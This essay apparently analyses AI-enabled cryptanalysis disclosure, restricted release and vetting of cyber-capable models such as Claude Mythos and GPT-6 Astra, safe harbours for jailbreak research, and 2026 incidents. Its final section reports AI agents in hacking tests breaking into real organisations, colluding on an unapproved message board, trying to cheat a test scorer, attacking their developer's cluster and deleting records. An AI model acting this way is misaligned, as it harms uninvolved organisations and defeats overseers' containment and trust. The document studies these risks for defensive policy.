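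The third difficulty is that a patch cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. Intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect encrypted data they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A cipher that fails in 2030 could expose a diplomatic message from 2026. Digital signatures carry less of this risk, because forging a signature is mainly useful while people still trust it. Cloudflare therefore planned to replace encryption before signatures. It now plans to replace both at the same time, by the end of 2027 instead of 2029, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

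A 90-day deadline starting on 2 December would expire in early March 2027, ten months before even Cloudflare expects to finish. Publishing then could give attackers a method while most organisations were still exposed. Waiting for everyone to move could take until the mid-2030s. Keeping the method secret for a few years has some value for recorded messages, since many secrets become less important with age. A finder could announce a publication date one or two years ahead, which would keep some pressure on slow organisations without setting a deadline they couldn't meet.

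### What a partial warning tells attackers

The December warning gave defenders enough information to start work. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use encryption, remove methods it does not approve, and isolate and monitor equipment they cannot fix immediately. The agency also asked for "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Many managers had known about the quantum threat for years but postponed the expense, so a warning from the NSA could help their engineers get funding.

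But the warning did not give engineers the information they needed to set priorities. Many systems now use a hybrid of an old cipher and a new one, commonly Curve25519 with ML-KEM, so that an attacker must break both. The review group recommends hybrids because one half can protect the user if the other fails. If the NBC report is right, Curve25519 may be much weaker than its users believe, which would leave them less protected against a future flaw in ML-KEM. Engineers would want to know this before choosing between Curve25519 and a larger curve.

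Attackers learned that a worthwhile discovery exists, and that alone may help them. A government with its own strong AI models might hesitate to use a lot of computing power on a search that could fail, but would be more willing if it knew someone else had succeeded. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the internet's address system. Vendors released patches together on 8 July, and he asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them publicly guessed the flaw 13 days later, and a security company accidentally confirmed it.

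People began the same kind of guessing in December 2026. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The guidance told operators to remove several common methods but accepted larger versions, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. This supports his inference but doesn't prove it, because the NSA's current list of approved methods for national security systems had never included the removed ones, and the agency had already required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. It might have published much the same guidance without any new discovery.

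Selective denial can also reveal a secret. Anthropic could have stopped the RSA rumour on 29 November with one sentence, and Kobeissi's criticism is fair if the company knew only about lattices. But if it also knew of a weakness in elliptic curves, as the later reports suggest, people would have asked about those next. A company that denies every false rumour but refuses to comment on a true one reveals which one is true. It can avoid this by never commenting on rumours, but then false ones spread unchecked. A better approach is to agree beforehand with outside cryptographers on a short public statement of what a result does not affect, and release it as soon as rumours start.

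The value of secrecy depends mainly on how soon someone else will make the same discovery, which is one of the questions in Shevlane and Dafoe's test. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness independently, a third laboratory could probably find it too, but rediscovery might take longer if each company found a different part of it. The public record does not show which happened.

### The cryptography dispute of 1977 to 1982

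The reported request to pause research has a precedent in the NSA's dispute with universities half a century ago. Until the mid-1970s governments did almost all serious work on ciphers. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford developed a method that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed another, RSA. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, and that academics would publish techniques that helped others break American ones.

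In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a conference on encryption. He warned that publishing papers on the subject could break the law on weapons exports. He wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later found that the NSA had not told him to send the letter, but it still frightened researchers. MIT delayed sending copies of the RSA paper to *Scientific American* readers who had requested it. At the conference in October, Hellman presented two of his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

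The government could also order inventors to keep their inventions secret, a power Meyer had not mentioned. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act to keep the device secret or face a fine or prison. He and his university objected publicly, and the government lifted the order within weeks. In May, Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to require approval before cryptographic research was published.

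The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In 1981 it recommended voluntary prepublication review:

1. An author sends a cryptography paper to the NSA at about the same time as circulating it to colleagues.
2. The agency reads it promptly and tells the author if it objects to any part, with as much explanation as secrecy allows.
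3. If they disagree, either can ask an advisory committee that includes outside experts with access to the classified reasons.
4. The author decides whether to publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that civilian computer systems needed open research to protect people's data, and that even voluntary restraints would discourage it. The NSA began reviewing papers, and some leading researchers, including Rivest, sent theirs. It objected to few of them, which suggests either that both sides' fears were exaggerated or that researchers with sensitive results did not submit them.

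The scheme faded in the 1980s without any formal decision to end it. Authors gained little from taking part and could ignore the agency's advice without penalty. The field also spread to countries where researchers had no reason to consult the NSA. In 1989 Xerox gave the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, on two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it. But a copy had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet and faced no legal consequences.

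Voluntary restraint may work better with AI companies than with academics, at least for a while. The NSA needed hundreds of academics to cooperate in the 1980s, whereas it reportedly approached two companies in 2026. Both companies already restrict access to their strongest models and have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But the public knows less about the terms of the reported pause than about the 1981 scheme, which let authors challenge an objection and make the final decision themselves.

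Many of the papers of the 1970s described better encryption, and suppressing them would have left civilians less secure. The undisclosed work of 2026 apparently concerns ways to break encryption that people already use. That makes a temporary delay in publication easier to justify, but not an indefinite pause on all cryptographic research, which would also stop work on replacements.

### Telling an agency that breaks codes

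An AI company that reports a weakness in encryption to the NSA is telling an agency that could exploit it. The United States needs to protect its own communications and read those of its adversaries, and the NSA does both. The agency's advice is valuable because it knows codebreaking, but that knowledge also gives foreign users, and some American ones, a reason to doubt that it will tell them everything.

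The clearest precedent is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. While designing it, IBM's researchers found a powerful method of attacking ciphers, later named differential cryptanalysis, and the company agreed with the NSA to keep it secret. IBM strengthened DES against the attack, but designers elsewhere did not know their own ciphers needed the same protection. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published the method around 1990, and used it to break a Japanese cipher called FEAL. IBM's secrecy had protected DES users but left others with weak products. The NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that could find a DES key in days.

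The NSA's more recent record is also mixed. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for several years before warning the company in 2017, after learning that someone had stolen the attack code. The thieves published the code that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals. In January 2020, the NSA promptly told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked elliptic curve certificates and let the company publicly credit the agency.

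The United States has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other member agencies, which normally have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them. A board with members from intelligence, defence and civilian departments then tries to agree on whether to disclose the flaw, and can vote if its members disagree. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it would be to American spies and police. The agencies reconsider each flaw they keep at least once a year.

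The process at least gives departments such as Commerce and Treasury a chance to argue for disclosure. Outsiders can't judge how well it works, because the government publishes little about its decisions. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but didn't say how many it kept secret.

The board's disclosure process is also a poor fit for a broken cipher, because disclosure normally means telling the vendor and a cipher has none. The board's choice matters less when a private company made the discovery, because the company can still publish. Such a discovery starts out unclassified, which may explain why the NSA reportedly asked for a pause and did not order one. If a company agreed to continue the work on a government-directed team, officials might gain enough control over new results to classify them. Researchers should settle whether officials would have that control before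 they join.

The NSA's behaviour in December is some evidence that it put defence first. It publicly urged everyone to replace vulnerable ciphers, which reduces the value of any attack on them, and it told at least one foreign partner. But the NSA still has a conflict of interest. Past messages stay encrypted under the old ciphers, and the NSA presumably has large archives of foreign traffic. It could protect Americans by speeding up the transition and still benefit from keeping the method secret.

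Companies could depend less on the agency by also reporting discoveries to a body that does not collect intelligence and so has no interest in reading users' messages. Anthropic gave drafts of the lattice result to both the government and independent cryptographers. No report indicates that the review group has seen the undisclosed discoveries. A few of its members could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public whether the official advice is adequate, without describing the method.

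### A clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities

A proposal from 2024 would make reporting of this kind routine. Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, set it out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which came out of an executive order in 2026, is a separate arrangement. The earlier proposal adapts the roles of software disclosure to the abilities of AI models, such as finding software flaws or helping someone design a pathogen:

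1. A finder, such as an AI developer or an outside evaluator, sees evidence that a model has a dangerous ability.
2. The finder reports it to a central clearinghouse, which the proposal calls the coordinator. Some reports could be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator assesses the report and decides whether it deserves further attention.
4. It passes important reports to defenders, meaning the government agencies and companies that can investigate the danger or reduce it.
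5. The defenders respond, for example by strengthening the model's safeguards or protecting the systems it could attack.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes widespread. Evidence that a model is getting much better at breaking ciphers would be enough, even if the finder has caused no harm and has not found a particular flaw.

Much of this coordination happened in 2026 without a formal clearinghouse. AI companies reported their discoveries, and the NSA acted as coordinator, consulting the companies about the threat and informing its British partner. Cloudflare received a briefing, and major technology companies were ready to support the public advice on the day it appeared. The voluntary approach therefore worked for those with the right contacts.

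It worked less well for smaller companies and the volunteers who maintain encryption software, who had to interpret two official statements that seemed to disagree. A coordinator with a duty to defenders could have prepared one statement and a confidential briefing for the maintainers of the most widely used software. The coordinator would still have had to keep the group small, because each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak.

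A clearinghouse might have helped more earlier. Anthropic's results on HAWK and AES in July were public evidence that models were improving at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. A coordinator could have compared them with other developers' unpublished results and asked NIST to prepare for a surprise. The government may have done something similar in private, since the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been using AI to test encryption standards for months. Only someone who receives reports from every laboratory can tell how often different models make the same discovery, and that frequency is the best available guide to how long a discovery will stay secret.

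The proposal also carries a risk of theft, because a central collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target for foreign spies, as the companies' own records are. The coordinator could reduce the damage from a theft by holding only a description of each discovery and leaving the full method with the finder, but it would then depend more on the finder's account. O'Brien's group designed its process around US institutions, so the process would not receive reports from a developer in another country whose government preferred to use the discovery.

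## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A software flaw is easier to disclose than a broken cipher because somebody can usually patch it. But in 2026 AI companies had models that could find many such flaws and write code to exploit them. The companies had to decide who could use these models, as well as who should be told about each flaw. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

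### Why the companies held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

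Anthropic expected other AI developers' models to gain similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible first. It published details of some flaws that software developers had already patched. For many of the others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Like Robert Hooke's anagram, the hash can later prove what the document contained without revealing it now.

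The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview against a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026 the model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are a better guide to attacks on poorly defended networks than to attacks on well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

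OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in stages. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its internal rules on dangerous abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

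- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

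OpenAI set the threshold and ran the tests, so the label depends on the company's own judgement. The new flaws are more convincing evidence than the scores because the software's maintainers can check whether they are real.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Both companies use a version of structured access, which Toby Shevlane set out in a 2022 chapter of that name. He wanted developers to limit what users can do with a model and to prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those limits. A developer that keeps the weights can also change the rules later, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 after releasing the weights.

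In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share a base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Fable 5, the public version, has conservative safeguards. Mythos 5 is only for selected partners and drops those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about hacking or biology, the safeguards can block it and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that this would also divert some legitimate security work.

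The safeguards seem to have little effect on most scientists' work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a test of scientific research tasks of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a later pair that also share one model. The gap comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened. But these scores are averages, and the safeguards might hinder a virologist far more than a physicist.

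The split also means that anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. OpenAI has the same problem with Astra. In its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore also screens requests with separate programs called classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk.

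### How Anthropic vets security teams

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to examine their own systems and open-source software, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join.

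On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to a much wider group through its Cyber Verification Program, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
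| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its registration details and confirms that it protects its accounts.

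Red Team Access requires more evidence of purpose. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, and can provide a recent client reference or a redacted report. All these organisations must confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices.

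Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and the programme normally requires that human reviewers be able to check requests flagged by automated systems. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this retention. Every tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Biology safeguards remain in place. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

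These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than what they will do. A certificate shows that a tester is competent, but a competent tester could still be a criminal. Anthropic also relies on organisations' own statements about many of their security measures. Linking each account to a known person and recording its use probably deters misuse more than the checks do.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

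OpenAI began with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits.

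OpenAI compared the access levels using a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when asked for a program that would bypass the prompts guarding a Mac's stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. A thief could have typed the same request, so protection at the Red level depends almost entirely on who is given an account.

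Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid account, and the identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if they remove the key or turn off the required account protection. Organisations describe their security work and how they intend to use the models. Those that want GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, need separate approval and can reach it through OpenAI's API only from approved network addresses.

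The public version of Astra can help plan a system's defences, review code and write patches, but its safeguards are meant to stop it writing exploits for unknown flaws or attacking well-defended targets. Blue approval, the lower tier, does not loosen these safeguards on its own. By late November OpenAI required an organisation to have Red approval before its staff could use Astra with fewer refusals. For a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, staff also had to turn Red on for each request. Blue approval therefore lifts fewer restrictions on the strongest models than it did on GPT-5.6 Sol.

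The contract terms in an August 2026 copy of OpenAI's application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, let the company suspend a customer at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone misuses the customer's approved credentials, the customer must cover claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on liability. Customers cannot share access with outsiders unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

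Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* points out that banks have to identify their customers in a similar way, but that American law also made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, even if the banks had chosen not to look. OpenAI's contract instead moves liability from the company that does the vetting to the customer.

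OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI has already found at least one technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. Its notice does not state how many people this affected or whether any of them should have been refused.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

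The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's online location from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company, and from its members' knowledge of how Anthropic had set up other models, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased models.

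The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that the group had kept using the model and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. If so, Anthropic had failed to cut the group off for about two weeks. A system that looks for hacking would not notice someone building a website. Careful vetting of the launch partners could not have helped either, because the group came in through a contractor. Anthropic needed to check that the person using each account was the one it had approved.

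A leak is much worse when the outsider gets the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. The French AI company Mistral gave a customer early access to a model, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees leaked it. Neither developer could get the copies back. Anthropic could close the contractor's account, and being able to cut off access this way is the main security advantage of structured access.

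### Outside researchers who test the safeguards

The Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak are for testing software and networks, so someone who wants to test a model's own safeguards needs different permission. Measuring a model's most dangerous capabilities also requires a version with the safeguards off. A tester with only the public GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it complete 1.5% of OpenAI's advanced requests and learned little about what it could do without safeguards.

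Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and models without the usual refusals, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others. A few private organisations also have contracts to test models before release. One is METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities.

The contracts can restrict what testers publish. METR disclosed that it had tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. The same year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would defeat its biology safeguards across a set of questions, but required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. A company has good reason to remove working attack methods from a report, but a veto over the conclusions is harder to justify,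 especially when the tester will want access to the next model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must meet the company's published criteria. The companies also agree not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts over good-faith tests, and normally not to delay publication of the results for more than 30 working days.

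A researcher without such an arrangement has less protection. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a company can close the account of someone who reports a jailbreak. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. An independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers so that companies wouldn't choose who evaluates them.

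Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue these researchers or close their accounts.

A criminal could falsely claim to be a researcher, but the proposed safe harbour depends on conduct, so it would not cover someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital or who kept the jailbreak secret. A company could also block dangerous answers while leaving the account open. The harder problem is that a company may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker until after it has given the attacker something useful. This is a reason to vet researchers who work on the most dangerous abilities, even under a safe harbour.

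*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper on the subject by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept many kinds of reports, and a centre that passes reports to other developers. The centre matters because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's. OpenAI has said it is working with others in the industry on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would help such a centre decide which reports are urgent.

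None of the researchers in Happe and Cito's survey who bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling the company, possibly also because they feared admitting to a breach of the terms. A safe harbour would remove that reason for silence.

Publishing a universal jailbreak would be dangerous now that Fable and Mythos are the same model. But Anthropic runs the model and can change the safeguards for every user at once. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, such a jailbreak is closer to a flaw in a website than to a broken cipher, so delaying publication by a few weeks should usually be enough.

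### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on one company's model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equivalent. In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would be available between August and November 2026, and one of Astra between January and April 2027.

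These dates are only a rough guide, because the lag may change between model generations, and a model that matches another on test tasks may still be worse at attacking a real company. But anyone who downloads a model can use it without a passport or security key, and can remove its refusals.

Anthropic relaxed its own restrictions at a similar pace. On 6 October, about six months after it announced Mythos Preview, independent researchers could apply for Defense Access to a newer Mythos model and expect a decision within two days. They still faced limits on offensive work, but access was no longer restricted to invited organisations.

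Six months is useful if defenders spend it finding and fixing flaws. The 10,000 flaws found by June suggest that Glasswing's partners were quick to find them. Fixing them takes longer, because maintainers have to check each report and write a patch that doesn't break something else. Even after a patch is released, a hospital scanner or factory controller may remain exposed for years. The restriction therefore mostly benefits people whose software updates automatically, and only delays the problem by a few months for owners of older equipment.

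### Favouritism and exclusion

Critics object to Anthropic and OpenAI's power over everyone else's defences. Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security companies can use the best tools. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Selective access also lets AI companies earn money from an ability they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

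Independent researchers also complain that they cannot apply for the tiers that allow the most advanced offensive work, although they may have the skill to do it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models still frequently refused many defenders' requests.

Access can also depend on politics. A US export order in June 2026 shut down other versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to the preview, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. European governments could reasonably conclude that they should not rely on an American company's programme for their defence.

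The best reply is that a patch protects people who never had access to the model. If Apple or the Linux developers fix a flaw, all their users benefit, including competitors and people in countries outside the programme. This justifies starting with the organisations that maintain the most widely used software. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought at the time that the restriction sounded necessary. The argument is weaker for a security company that uses the model to improve a product it sells, since only its customers benefit.

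Anthropic has also funded work outside the large companies. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Under the same announcement, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could scan their code with Mythos 5 through a security product.

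These measures widen access, but the companies still decide who gets it. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the failure. Neither programme's published rules include an appeal to anyone outside the company. By contrast, Microsoft let IBBIS's committee decide who could have its restricted protein data.

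Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right organization to run large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and admit a competitor that a company might prefer to exclude. It would have to work quickly, because if open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a three-month appeal could use up most of the advantage the applicant was seeking.

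## Hacking tests that reached real organisations in 2026

The access rules for Mythos and Astra apply to customers. AI companies and their contractors also run such models with fewer safeguards to test how dangerous they are. In several of these tests in 2026, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation.

Measuring a dangerous ability is dual-use research. Testers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests and tell the model to attack a simulated target. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model has to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The results help a company decide which safeguards the public version needs. But during the test, the company is running a model that is skilled at hacking and has been told to attack, and only the test environment prevents it from reaching other people's computers.

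The tests also encourage behaviour that makes a model hard to contain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. So even a very rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. During the tests, models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

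Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also used an account at another company to store material for the attack, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They then turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one cluster of machines. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

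OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* relays the findings that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

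The investigators found no grand plan behind the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Some had read the published version of the test, in which the scorer also checks how a contestant got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

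The design of the test contributed. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given the agents a lot of computing power and no good way to give up.

aicentral reports in *Thinking Outside the Box* that commercial AI models refused on safety grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face's security team used open-weight models on its own machines. The attacking agents had been running with those safeguards reduced.

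### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

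Three organisations suffered break-ins:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so that it was online. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
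- **An internal research model** broke into one company's web application after failing to reach its intended target. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

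Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It took some comfort from the newest model having stopped unprompted. Anthropic's later assessment is much less reassuring. When researchers restarted that model from points in its transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported in the assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in the July report.

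Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing early was still right, since the victims needed to know, but the public should treat a company's first explanation as provisional. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take months, but suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

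In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The rate for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was roughly 30%, which is still too high to do without containment.

Models from Meta and Google also reached real organisations in tests that Irregular ran. A contractor with several large clients can repeat one mistake for each of them, so checking the contractor once could protect them all. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the four companies' models reached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic described over the summer, though the count depends on whether it refers to organisations or machines.

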